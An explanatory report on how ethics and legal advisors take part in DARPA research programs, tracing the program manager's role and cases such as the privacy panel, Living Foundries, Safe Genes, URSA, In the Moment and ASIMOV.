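# How ethics and legal advisors work inside DARPA research programs

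## How a DARPA program runs and where advice can enter

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for research that is likely to fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. President Eisenhower founded it in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It is part of the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense now uses. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and other laboratories, which it calls "performers", to do the research under contract. Industry received 62% of the money in fiscal 2020 and universities 18%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). For fiscal 2026, DARPA lists an enacted budget of $4.322 billion and six technical offices. In May it announced new names for two of the offices (DARPA, 2026).

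Many of the resulting programs raise questions that engineering alone cannot answer, such as who else might use a technology or who would be harmed if it went wrong. DARPA calls these ethical, legal and societal implications, or ELSI, and for some programs it consults ELSI advisors, who are usually ethicists, lawyers or other experts from outside the agency. The label goes back to the Human Genome Project. In 1988 James Watson, the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health, announced that part of its budget would pay for studying its effects on society (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*).

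What an advisor can accomplish depends heavily on when the advice arrives, and on one official.

### The program manager

That official is the program manager, who thinks up a program, argues for it inside the agency, picks the teams and runs the work. DARPA has roughly 100 program managers and starts about 50 new programs a year, according to its *Introducing ELSI* (2024). Managers come from universities, industry and government for a short fixed term, currently two years with a possible extension to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* Terms used to be longer. Kathleen Fisher's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) gave the maximum as six years.

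In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof lists what a program manager controls. Managers decide which problem to fund, set the metrics for success, select the performers, choose which designs to advance and which to abandon, and oversee the handover to whoever develops the technology further. Crootof wrote the essay in a personal capacity while serving as DARPA's first ELSI visiting scholar. Crootof writes that nobody at DARPA is, or should be, legally liable for these choices, but wants managers to feel morally answerable for them early on. That is a large part of the case for having advisors.

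The director of the manager's office and the director of DARPA must both agree before a program starts or stops, according to the Congressional Research Service. Descriptions of the manager as all-powerful also come largely from DARPA and its alumni. Cheney and Van Atta traced the origins of nine programs in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* and found that the idea sometimes came from the top of the agency, the armed services or Congress. They also found that the director who led DARPA for most of the 2000s exercised unusually strong control over it. They warn that their cases are not a random sample. Still, no account contradicts the view that the manager is the person an advisor has to persuade.

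That person may also leave halfway through the program. Fisher conceived and launched HACMS, a four-and-a-half-year, $80 million program, but ran only the first half. When a manager leaves, the program can lose any advice that only the manager knew.

### From idea to approval

HACMS is a convenient example because Fisher has described each step of the program. Its goal was to show that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, could protect real military vehicles from hackers. Most specialists thought the methods worked only on toy problems.

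At this point a program is predecisional, meaning the manager is still designing it and DARPA has neither approved nor announced it. The manager's main task is to answer the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. The manager must explain, without jargon, what they are trying to do; how people do it today and where current practice falls short; what is new in the approach and why it should succeed; who would care and what difference success would make; what the risks are; what it will cost and how long it will take; and which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked. Fisher adds the question of why DARPA in particular should get involved. To find the answers, the manager talks to many people in different fields.

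Applicants for program manager jobs submit a program concept built on these questions, but the concept often changes after they are hired. Joshua Elliott, a program manager from 2017 to 2023, estimated in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that nine times out of ten, a new manager ends up running a modified version of the original pitch or something else entirely.

None of the Heilmeier questions mentions ethics or law. Whether such matters come up depends on how broadly a manager reads the questions about risk and about what difference success would make. Crootof gives the example of a drive that uses magnets to propel a submarine silently. On a narrow reading, the risks are that the magnetic fields will be too weak or that the electrodes will corrode. A broader reading also covers what happens if the drive works, including how far the field reaches, whether it could set off mines,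 and whether it disturbs whale song or fish migration. DARPA has such a program, called PUMP, and its manager had identified the environmental question and planned research on it before Crootof arrived.

The example shows that a manager can do this without an advisor, but also that the result depends on what one person happens to think of. A committee of the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering made the same point about research funding generally in *Mechanisms for Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues* (2014). Agencies expect good judgment from their officials but mostly give them no systematic guidance on ethical questions, so an official may not notice when a judgment is needed.

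At the predecisional stage, an advisor can question anything about a program, including whether it should exist. Crootof writes that spotting a harmful use "might scuttle a program", or lead the manager to pursue the same goal by other means. Changes also cost least at this stage, which is the National Research Council committee's main argument for starting early. DARPA introduced its ELSI assessment in 2024 for programs at this stage. But because nothing has been built yet, the advisor has to guess at uses. Crootof acknowledges that someone at the agency in 1969, looking at the network protocols that became the internet, might have foreseen email but probably not social media or botnets.

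This stage ends when the program is approved. The manager first pitches it within one technical office, then to the Tech Council, which consists of the office heads and the agency's leadership. Fisher describes a thirty-minute presentation followed by thirty minutes of questions. According to DARPA (2016), the director and deputy director make the final decision, and managers there describe revising the pitch for months beforehand. An approved program has a budget and a goal. Elliott says that managers have broad latitude over how they reach the goal, so they can still easily take advice about method. But an advisor who thinks the goal itself is mistaken now has to get the director to reverse a decision.

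### The solicitation and the choice of performers

Next the manager writes the solicitation, usually a broad agency announcement, to tell potential performers the program's purpose, what DARPA wants them to do and how they are to work together. The requirements can be very exact. In a 2016 solicitation, DARPA asked for a booster that could carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days. The solicitation also splits the work into technical areas. Elliott's program ASIST, which aimed to develop AI that could coach a small human team, had one area for building the AI agents, another for psychology and social science, and a third in which a single team built the test environment and ran the evaluations.

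This document is probably the best place for an advisor to turn a concern into a requirement. In the submarine case, the manager can require performers to measure the magnetic field and study its effects, and the work then has a budget and a deadline. A technical area for studying the people affected is also much easier to add while the document is being drafted than after the money has been committed elsewhere.

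Much of a program is fixed once its solicitation is published. The manager and a committee of government experts judge proposals against the criteria in the solicitation, and the office's leadership approves the selection. An advisor can also read the proposals and flag a troubling one, as the advisory committee for an early synthetic biology program did. But if the criteria don't include the advisor's concern, the evaluators have little basis for preferring a team that takes it seriously.

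### Phases, metrics and the handover

The program then runs in timed phases. The manager sets milestones in advance, and DARPA judges each contract by them. At the end of a phase, DARPA may drop some performers, a step called a down-select. Supervision is close during each phase. Elliott describes meetings of up to 200 people every six months, working-group calls five times a week, and day-long site visits to each performer. The agency's leadership generally reviews a program only once a year.

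Advisors have many chances to give advice during a program, and designs can change late. In one of Elliott's programs, performers had spent four years and $10–12 million on software for extracting causal knowledge from text. When large language models arrived, Elliott replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model. A manager willing to do that for technical reasons could presumably change an interface or a default setting on an advisor's suggestion.

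The metrics are a harder problem because a performer whose place in the next phase depends on a score has good reason to treat even sensible advice as a distraction if it doesn't raise that score. During a phase, performers are therefore most likely to act on advice that also improves their performance, or when the program manager is willing to change what the program measures. Crootof lists metrics among the things advisors can help select, and the time to do that is mostly before the first phase begins.

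DARPA does stop programs. In 2015 it ended work on ALASA, a scheme for launching small satellites from aircraft. Tests had shown that the propellant was dangerously volatile, and commercial companies were making launches cheaper. DARPA presents this as a sign of health, and perhaps it is, but the reasons were technical and commercial. An ELSI advisor who wants a program stopped can only try to convince the people who can stop it.

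HACMS had its final test in 2017. Professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots aboard. The hackers started with full control of one isolated section of its mission computer but failed to break out of that section.

After the last phase, a military service or a company takes over the technology, a step DARPA calls transition. DARPA pays for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, but generally not for the later stages that turn a prototype into a system troops can use. One DARPA manager estimated that a transition can take up to five or ten years. During transition, an advisor can still influence which partners the manager approaches and what warnings accompany the prototype, but neither the advisor nor the manager controls how the new owner uses it.

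Future users have more leverage than advisors because they can prevent a device from being adopted by refusing to use it, and an ethicist who dislikes a design has no equivalent power. When the program manager Jeff Rogers described a planned blast sensor to Special Forces soldiers, they said they would never wear it. The design changed, and US forces were soon wearing 10,000 of the new version.

The time between prototype and use may also be shrinking. DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reports that DARPA now also wants to speed up the operational deployment of AI and robotics. If so, there will be less time after the research ends to catch what the program missed.

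### Advice and binding checks

The National Research Council committee distinguished binding mechanisms, whose rulings the parties must accept, from nonbinding ones, which are meant to encourage thought. ELSI advice is nonbinding, so a program manager can listen to it and do nothing, even when DARPA requires the consultation. For example, the Congressional Research Service reported in 2021 that managers of neuroscience programs had to engage an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project. The committee also argued that military research assumes developing weapons can be ethical, so the process must control input from people who reject that premise. This would leave advisors free to question a particular weapon but not weapons development in general.

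Two other checks are binding, and readers easily confuse them with ELSI advice. Institutional review boards, established by federal law, must approve an institution's federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. They protect the safety of the people taking part. A board can block an experiment on volunteers, but its review does not cover what an army might later do with the results.

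The other is the legal review of weapons, in which military lawyers examine whether the normal or expected use of a new weapon is consistent with the law of war. They need not foresee every misuse. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) applies to "any intended development" of a weapon as well as to its purchase. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* describes the regulation as calling for review early in acquisition, including the research and development phases. The committee's 2014 statement that research and development is not subject to this review therefore no longer holds in every case.

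That regulation governs the Army, which does not include DARPA. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), on autonomous weapons, does apply to DARPA, since it covers the defense agencies and applies to design and development as well as use. The department requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before "formal development", and a slightly different three to approve it again before fielding, with exceptions for some types of system. This policy approval is in addition to the lawyers' review. The department still lists the directive in its *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*.

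So the 2014 statement no longer states the current rule, but it probably still describes most DARPA research fairly well. Both the Army's review and the autonomy approval apply to a weapon that somebody intends to develop or buy. A typical DARPA program ends with a proof of concept, often in an area where the military need was unclear at the start, so there may be no weapon for a lawyer to review. The difficult case is a program that builds a prototype of an autonomous weapon, because the need for review or approval then depends largely on when research becomes "formal development".

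## The first panels: privacy, Living Foundries and Safe Genes

In 2002 DARPA began Total Information Awareness, a program to find terrorists by searching enormous collections of personal data, such as travel and financial records. Critics saw it as mass surveillance, and Congress ended most of the funding the next year. DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, a project to predict political events by letting people trade on them as in a futures market, was also cancelled. Opponents objected that it might give someone a financial motive for terrorism. *Findings and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the National Academies' 2014 report on military research, describes that cancellation as also a scientific loss, because DARPA never fully explored a method that had some support in the literature.

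### The privacy panel

In August 2010 Tom Kalil, then deputy director for policy at the White House science office, publicized DARPA's response to this history. According to his *DARPA Develops New Privacy Principles* (2010), the agency had promised an internal privacy ombudsman, an independent Privacy Review Panel, joint work with the National Science Foundation on personal data, and a National Academy of Sciences study of the ethics of new technology. That study became the 2014 report, so the committee that assessed DARPA's early panels was working at DARPA's request.

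The panel of privacy scholars and experts in policy and technology met DARPA in February 2011 to discuss how privacy law affected the agency's programs and to help it set up an internal process for privacy accountability. According to the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, panel members were then meant to advise program managers individually, early in each program. A manager planning software to analyze personal records, for example, could ask which laws applied while the data and design were still easy to change. The ombudsman would work with the Pentagon's privacy office. DARPA promised independent review of classified work, which it could not discuss openly.

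The committee's account describes a plan and comes largely from DARPA's own website, on a page that DARPA had removed by the time the report came out. The committee does not name a program that changed because of the panel. Today DARPA states that it evaluates research programs for their effects on privacy and civil liberties and provides ways to reduce those effects, but it is unclear whether the panel still exists.

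### The Living Foundries committee

DARPA modeled an advisory committee for Living Foundries, a synthetic biology program, on the privacy panel. The program set out to make biology more like engineering, with tools for designing microbes that produce useful molecules and for growing them at scale, according to EBRC's *Renee Wegrzyn*, a biography of one of its managers. The committee's job was to advise the program's staff on questions these microbes could raise about safety, misuse and who benefits.

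Its remit, as the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering describe it, covered almost the whole life of a program:

- It helped shape solicitations.
- It read all incoming proposals and flagged potential problems in advance.
- It followed the research and flagged issues as they emerged.
- It assessed how DARPA should release and publicize results. In biology this can be a safety question, since a published method is available to everyone.
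- It assessed possible applications of the research.

In principle this was a strong position, because the committee could influence what DARPA asked for and then see who was offering to do it. But the 2014 account describes most of the committee's working methods in the future tense. The only meeting it reports as having happened is a day-long session in 2012 to introduce DARPA officials to the ELSI side of synthetic biology. One-on-one conversations with program managers and retreats with the research teams were still planned.

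The committee could give feedback directly to performers, who could then change an experiment without waiting for DARPA. It could also reach DARPA's director, but only through the program manager. Going through the manager makes sense for routine advice, since the manager knows the program best and would have to carry out any change. It works less well when the advisors think the manager has made a mistake, because the manager then has to pass on a complaint about their own program.

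There was also no set procedure for handling a serious problem. DARPA reasonably expected cases to differ too much for one process to suit them all, but this meant that nobody had to answer an objection by a deadline or explain why they had rejected it. DARPA did give the members an unusual freedom by encouraging them to discuss their work with anyone they chose, inside or outside the agency. An advisor who can talk to colleagues, journalists or members of Congress has some leverage even without a formal vote, though there is no public example of a committee member using that leverage.

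Named advisors are also hard to link to particular advice. NYU, for instance, has listed the bioethicist Arthur Caplan as DARPA's ethics advisor on synthetic biology, without naming a program.

### Safe Genes and its code of ethics

Renee Wegrzyn, who managed Living Foundries for a time, also ran Safe Genes. DARPA launched the program in July 2017 with seven teams and a planned $65 million over four years. It covered gene editing and gene drives, genetic elements that are inherited more often than usual and can spread a trait through a whole population, such as a population of mosquitoes. The teams were to find ways to control and block gene editors and to remove engineered genes from a population. All the work took place in contained facilities, and DARPA ruled out releasing any organisms.

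Wegrzyn said in DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017) that ethics and technology development were "inextricable" in gene editing. The program had independent experts advise both DARPA and the teams on legal, ethical, environmental, dual-use and responsible innovation (LEEDR) issues. Dual-use research is research that could serve harmful as well as beneficial ends. One advisor was Sam Weiss Evans, a scholar of science and technology studies, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Sam Weiss Evans*. The experts' advice supplemented the usual reviews of animal use and biosafety, according to DARPA's *Safe Genes*.

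The teams also had to talk to regulators and, in some cases, to communities that were considering gene editing. They could run extra experiments to answer the concerns they heard, which gave outsiders a fairly direct way to affect the science. For example, if a regulator asked whether a gene drive would stop spreading, a team could test that.

DARPA separately paid for ethics work inside one of the research teams, whose project was called Controlling and Countering Gene Editing in Mosquitoes. The team's members wrote a code of ethics, which Annas, Beisel and colleagues published in 2021 as *A Code of Ethics for Gene Drive Research*. Of its 18 authors, only George Annas of Boston University lists a center for law or ethics as an affiliation. Most of the others belong to laboratories and departments in fields such as pathology, biology and engineering, including Keith Joung, who led the Safe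 Genes team at Massachusetts General Hospital.

The authors began by collecting the values that national commissions had already endorsed for this kind of research. In June 2017 they surveyed the team, which ranked responsible science first, environmental impact and community engagement second, and transparency third. Members agreed by nine to one that developing a code should be a priority. They then revisited the draft code in monthly discussions, a loose version of the Delphi method, in which a group returns to its conclusions over several rounds until it agrees. They also sent a draft to selected gene drive researchers and published an earlier version in a law journal.

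The code is a pledge in the first person. A scientist who adopts it promises to:

- refuse research that is intended to help biological warfare or terrorism, or is highly likely to do so
- keep assessing risks before and after any release, and promptly disclose dangers
- identify, minimize and justify harm to public health, animals, plants and the environment
- begin wide public discussion as early as is practical, especially with the people most likely to feel the effects

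When the authors discussed the last promise, they agreed that engagement should give a community "a meaningful opportunity to accept or reject the project". The code is weaker and commits scientists only to a consultation that honestly identifies the burdens and benefits. A researcher could therefore consult a village, be clearly refused, and go ahead without violating the code as written.

Nobody had to sign the code, which Annas and colleagues offered to anyone who found it useful. They stated that their views were not those of the Department of Defense. They hoped that journals and funders might eventually refuse to publish or fund work that did not meet the code's standards. They conceded that the wording was vague and expected it to become more precise as people applied it to real cases, much as judges develop common law. They published the code in the last of the four years DARPA had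 planned for Safe Genes, too late to guide most of the program's experiments. If the ethics work influenced those experiments, it probably did so through the monthly discussions.

By October 2019 DARPA had cut the seven teams to four, including the one at Massachusetts General Hospital. In DARPA's *Safe Genes Tool Kit Takes Shape* (2019), Wegrzyn described the first phase as a way to find out which lines of research were most promising. DARPA did not say whether the independent experts had any part in choosing the four. DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024) presents Safe Genes as one of three examples of ethical advice continuing throughout a program. Advisors could easily be useful in Safe Genes because safety was already its technical goal, so advice to make a gene drive easier to contain would also have helped a team meet that goal.

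### Advisors inside and outside the project

Safe Genes had advisors both inside and outside the research teams. A committee of the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering had compared the two arrangements three years before the program began. ELSI researchers who work inside a technical project can easily find out what the scientists are doing, and the committee thought this knowledge was often essential for questions about subjects such as biosecurity. The scientists can also use what the ELSI researchers learn. But in some members' experience, researchers in this position often got too little money and had little freedom to set their own agenda. The committee also warned of co-optation, in which an organization carries out a safeguard in a way that undermines its purpose. For example, an ethicist might join a project to question it and end up mainly reassuring the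 public about it.

ELSI researchers who work separately have more control over their money and their questions, but find it harder to connect their work to what happens in the laboratory. The committee thought that either arrangement could succeed and that an agency could use both. It based this view on its members' experience, not on a systematic comparison.

Historical research on genomics gives this worry some support. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) uses documents and interviews to trace how ethicists came to work inside large genomics projects in the United States. It concludes that the practice grew out of struggles over how far ethicists could question the science, and that it constrained the topics and methods of ELSI research. When the Human Genome Project created its ELSI program, some bioethicists feared that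 it would mainly shield the project from criticism, while some genome scientists feared that it would police them. Genomics research at the National Institutes of Health differs from DARPA's work, but in both settings an ethicist whose position depends on a project has a similar problem in criticizing it.

The gene drive code fits this picture only in part. Its authors had the access that the committee valued, with years of regular discussion among people who knew the experiments well. They also promised to refuse some kinds of research, which would be unexpected in a document meant only to reassure. But they mention DARPA only as the source of their funding, and do not discuss whether a military sponsor makes gene drive research harder for other countries to trust, a question an outside critic would probably raise early. Several of them also disclosed patent applications or financial interests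 in gene editing. None of this proves co-optation, but most of the people who drafted the rules would also have to follow them.

It is harder to say whether the ethics work lacked money, because DARPA's 2017 announcement gives only a total for Safe Genes, with no separate sum for ethics. James Watson, by contrast, publicly promised up to 3% of the Human Genome Project's budget for such work. Three percent of the Safe Genes total would have been just under $2 million.

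Time can be just as scarce. Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, a DARPA neurotechnology program, tested whether stimulating the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart, lungs and gut, could help people learn skills such as marksmanship and foreign languages. Seven universities took part, and the team at Arizona State had its own ethicist. At the kickoff meeting, an outside advisor, the neuroscientist Steven Hyman, led a 90-minute discussion of ethics among all the teams.

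In the Defense One account (2018), Hyman said one concern was that a device that sends signals into the brain, rather than only reading them, would almost certainly also affect circuits involved in social and moral emotions. He thought it was impossible to predict how this would change the way soldiers fight. The researchers also asked whether a superior could order someone to use the technology, and whether schools or employers might discriminate based on genetic tests for who would respond to it. The program manager, Doug Weber, recalled mainly that "we ran out of time."

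Every team heard serious questions in the kickoff discussion. But a kickoff takes place after DARPA has chosen the goal and the performers, and a university laboratory could not settle these policy questions. Weber expected the Arizona State ethicist to keep looking for problems as the work went on, which is an advantage of having someone inside a team, but this ethicist belonged to only one of the seven teams.

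The Living Foundries committee may have been the best compromise, because its members came from outside the research teams but could read the proposals and follow the work. Still, outsiders aren't completely independent. The National Academies committee pointed out that an outside advisor may soften a criticism for fear that the agency won't ask them back, though an outsider presumably has less to lose than an employee.

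### The process recommended in 2014

DARPA had attached its Living Foundries advisors to a single program. The committee recommended that agencies funding this kind of military research instead check every project, classified ones included, and keep checking after the work had begun. It gave an example of how this could work:

1. Researchers applying for money say which ELSI concerns they think their work raises.
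2. Someone at the agency reads every proposal and makes their own judgment. Most proposals will raise nothing new and go straight on to the normal funding process. The committee thought this would rarely, if ever, take up one employee's full time.
3. A committee of agency staff, with outside experts when it needs them, reviews the rest. It asks how likely and how serious each problem is and whether the researchers can reduce it. It can decide that no action is necessary, recommend changes, recommend against funding, or refer the matter to more senior officials.
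4. The agency looks at funded projects again, perhaps every year, including those that raised no concerns at first.

The repeated checks matter because a project goes ahead if the first reader misses a real problem, and only later monitoring can then catch the mistake. If the reader worries about a harmless project, the reviewers can clear it at the next step. The committee expected some problems to be missed, since it thought nobody could reliably predict where a new technology would lead. It suggested that people who already knew a project carry out the later checks with people who did not, even though this would take more staff time.

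Besides approving or rejecting a project, an agency could slow it down, change it, or pay for research into its social effects alongside the technical work. The committee let each agency decide whether to hold the review before, during or after the funding decision, as long as the results could still change the proposal.

The committee also wanted a specific person or office to be responsible for these issues across the agency, though it did not insist on a particular structure. It described how companies doing dangerous work assign engineers and quality inspectors who answer both to the project's manager and to a separate head of engineering or quality. An inspector who sees a bad practice can report it to someone who doesn't run the project. The Living Foundries committee, by contrast, could reach the director only through the program manager. Reviewers under the proposed arrangement would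 still only have made recommendations, but they could have taken objections to someone other than the program manager.

The committee worried most that its own plan would become bureaucratic. Large organizations can turn a sensible policy into a checklist that people fill in without thinking, so the committee asked for as little procedure as possible and a periodic review of the process itself. It also recommended training program managers and recording past cases and their outcomes, so that the lessons outlast any one manager. Its suggestions for bringing in knowledge that managers could not be expected to have included hiring outside experts full-time for a year or two. DARPA's later ELSI visiting scholars, such as Crootof, resemble that proposal.

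## Working groups in AI programs: URSA, In the Moment and ASIMOV

The fullest public record of ELSI advisors at work comes from Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a DARPA program on drones and AI for fighting in cities. According to DARPA's *URSA*, the program aimed to develop autonomous systems that could tell hostile people from innocent ones before US troops encountered either. Humans would still decide how to respond.

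URSA's program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, compared its approach to a traffic checkpoint. When a van speeds toward a checkpoint, soldiers don't know what the driver intends. They put up a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare, and learn from each reaction. Similarly, an URSA drone on a street would approach an unknown person, give an instruction such as "turn north", watch the response, perhaps try again, and pass everything it had recorded to a human.

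Four performers worked on the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Company, SRI International and Soar Technology. They won contracts worth a combined $22.6 million in December 2018 and January 2019. The phase was to last 18 months and end with a demonstration by each team, after which Root expected to keep about two of them, according to FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*

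### URSA's panel

Root also had a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics to advise on URSA's legal, moral and ethical (LME) issues. It began work before DARPA awarded the contracts, then met every three months and gave written technical guidance. Root told FCW that the guidance had to be technical because "the performers just want a number." A warning shot is clearly more dangerous than a spoken message, but software that compares the two needs a number for the danger of each.

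In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, Root called this "the first time we've considered this program approach" and said earlier programs might have looked at ethics at the end. That seems to conflict with the earlier Living Foundries committee, which was also meant to advise from the start, though Root may have meant only the office that ran URSA, or only military robotics. URSA has a better claim to be the first program known to have held regular meetings, since the public record shows only one session of the Living Foundries committee. Root does not say whether the panel met early enough to influence URSA's solicitation.

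One of the advisors was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He was surprised that DARPA had picked URSA for this treatment, because drones under human supervision did not seem to raise many difficult ethical questions. He thought the main issue was how the system presented information to people. He was comfortable with a machine that reported facts, but less so with one that made judgments.

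URSA could easily slip from reporting a fact, such as that a man has ignored three warnings, to making a judgment, such as that he is hostile. Root told FCW that once civilians had been given every chance to leave, "anyone left would then have hostile intent." But later in the interview, Root said that a person who stayed outside might have a very good reason, be deaf, or not have heard the drone over the noise. Root also pointed out that innocent suspects are often the angriest under interrogation, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. If a soldier's screen showed what such a person did instead of labeling the person a threat, the soldier could think about it without being pushed toward one conclusion.

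### From a legal rule to a design requirement

Owen Daniels and Brian Williams worked on URSA's legal and ethical analysis at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, give an example of how a legal rule can change a machine's design:

1. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to treat a person as a civilian if they don't know which the person is.
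2. A system that is unsure about someone must therefore ask a human operator before it does anything that could cause that person disproportionate harm.
3. The operator needs time to look at the evidence and answer. The developers therefore have to decide at the outset which decisions belong to the machine and which to the operator, and design the system so that the answer can arrive in time.

Root's van example shows how demanding the third step can be. Root said that soldiers have 15 seconds between seeing a van traveling at 55 miles per hour and the moment it could explode, and the van covers about 370 meters in that time. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to study the video and reply. The system then has to send its question within five seconds, while the van is still about 245 meters away. That deadline affects which camera the drone carries and how far ahead of the patrol it flies,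 both of which are expensive to change late in development. The developers also have to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Given the rule in the first step, silence presumably should not count as permission.

Daniels and Williams also wanted developers to keep a separate written record of ethical risks, like the one they already keep for technical risks. It would describe in plain language what the system depends on, where it could fail, and at which points in a mission control passes between machine and human. Writing this down can expose simple problems. For example, subcontractors sometimes use different names for the same component, which makes the whole system hard for an outsider to assess.

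The analysis can also reveal gaps in existing knowledge. Daniels and Williams mention a lack of research on how reliably AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior from images, a serious gap for a program that depended on reading people's reactions. Descriptions of the places where a system will operate often come from soldiers' memories of combat, and suitable training data often doesn't exist. Daniels and Williams suggest that officials pay for studies to fill such gaps, which could also help later programs. They admit that this work adds costs for developers, but expect it to prevent worse trouble at later reviews. DARPA paid for their work, and they do not name a feature that URSA's teams changed because of it.

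### Did the advice make a difference?

Crootof writes that the URSA group recommended making the system more transparent and explainable, with an interface that was more intuitive and less likely to bias the operator. The performers welcomed many of these recommendations as "simply good engineering" and changed their designs. As a result, operators had more information and options, which reduced the risk of certain accidents.

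In a podcast interview, Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), Crootof described an advisory group she had belonged to for a DARPA program. The members did not know that the program included an experiment in which one track would use their ideas and another would not. But the performers regarded every recommendation as good engineering and didn't want to build the version without them, so DARPA gave up the comparison. The performer that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all the technical targets and go on to the next phase. Crootof added that the program stayed on schedule.

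Crootof did not name the program. The remark about good engineering suggests it was URSA, but no public source confirms this, and Root had planned to advance about two performers, not one.

Whichever program it was, the story can't show that the advice caused the success. By abandoning the comparison, DARPA lost the chance to see how the work would have gone without the advice. A well-run team is probably quicker to take up good suggestions and also more likely to meet its targets, so the team's skill could explain both. A team that was ahead of schedule might also have had time for advice that its rivals had to ignore. If the program was URSA, there were only four teams, so a single winner would have a one in four chance of being the top adopter by luck.

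Even a completed experiment might not have shown whether the advice helped. With two teams on each track, a single winner would come from the advised track half the time even if the advice were useless. Having each team build two versions, one with the advice and one without, would have been better because the same people would have made both. Crootof's description does not make clear which design DARPA had in mind.

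The story is better evidence that engineers will use ethics advice when they have a choice, but these recommendations also improved the product. Neither of Crootof's accounts includes a case where caution reduced performance, such as a drone finishing a timed test more slowly because it waited ten seconds for an operator's answer.

### In the Moment

DARPA gave advisors a more formal role in its In the Moment program, which concerns AI for battlefield triage (deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties). Experienced medics often disagree about these decisions, so there is no set of correct answers to test an algorithm against. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends, but if a computer's outline falls within the range of theirs, it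 is about as good as they are. In the Moment would likewise record how trusted people decide and check whether an algorithm's decisions fall within their range.

The program would then compare decisions made by an algorithm matched to human experts, an ordinary algorithm and a human. Triage professionals would see the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust with the job.

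One of the solicitation's four technical areas was policy and practice. Its teams were to supply legal, moral and ethical expertise, help develop future Pentagon policy, oversee a process for building ethics into development, and hold events for policy experts outside the program. DARPA announced in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that it had chosen IDA, which had also worked on URSA, and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security to provide ELSI experts throughout the research. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, gives the experts' fields as behavioral and cognitive science, philosophy, law and policy.

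Because the advisors had their own area of the program, they did not depend on a manager's spare time or money. But their employers were now contractors on the program, required to promote it to policymakers as well as question it, which renews an old concern about embedded ethicists.

They had reason to question the design, because professionals might trust an algorithm that doesn't deserve it, and the blind test measures only their trust. An algorithm that matches human experts will also share their faults. If most medics tend to overlook quiet patients, for example, a well-matched algorithm will overlook them too. These problems matter more because the first program manager, Matt Turek, expected the research to support fully automated decisions as well as ones that a human could override.

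Public sources contain little evidence of what the advisors changed. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) lists Dave Cotting and Sarah Daly of IDA and Lauren Diaz and Ellie Tyler of the Maryland laboratory among the performers and advisors who spoke on its podcast. By then Patrick Shafto had replaced Turek as program manager. DARPA had planned to move from small-unit triage to mass casualties in the second phase, but one performer reports in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its second-phase work deals with cybersecurity. No public source connects that change with the advisors. In September 2025 DARPA (2025) was still looking for small businesses to work on measuring how closely algorithms match trusted humans.

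### ASIMOV

In January 2024 DARPA published a solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), for a program devoted entirely to ethics. ASIMOV develops tests to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous weapon and how well the weapon handles it. The program does not build weapons itself. The tests are based on the Pentagon's five AI principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA planned two one-year phases.

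DARPA justifies the approach in the solicitation by stating that its recent programs performed better when their technical work explicitly included military values, but it doesn't name those programs. If it was thinking of the comparison that Crootof described, it was relying on weak evidence.

DARPA planned to hire a contractor to lead an ELSI group whose members would bring perspectives from "outside military operational values". The group had four tasks:

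- comment as DARPA set the conditions for the tests and judged the simulated scenes
- advise performers while they built their tests and tried them on existing algorithms
- help performers break military values down into things they could measure
- review how ethically the algorithms behaved in each round of testing

Performers had to support the group's meetings, so they couldn't avoid it. But DARPA promised only to "review input" from the group and gave it no vote on which performers to keep. DARPA also said it did not intend to set up a federal advisory committee. Such committees generally have to meet in public and release their records, so outsiders can learn more about them than about a contractor's group.

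The group may have had real influence over one measure, compactness. In the second phase, performers had to make their tests use fewer inputs while still handling at least 90% of the cases they had handled before. A test that went from 100 inputs to 40 would have a compactness of 2.5. Choosing which 60 to drop is an ethical decision, because an input that detects bystanders in a rare situation might barely affect the percentage but matter a great deal when that situation arises. The solicitation says that DARPA, the ELSI group and military operators must agree on the exact definition of compactness. Elsewhere it leaves the target to the performers and the military's testers and doesn't mention the group.

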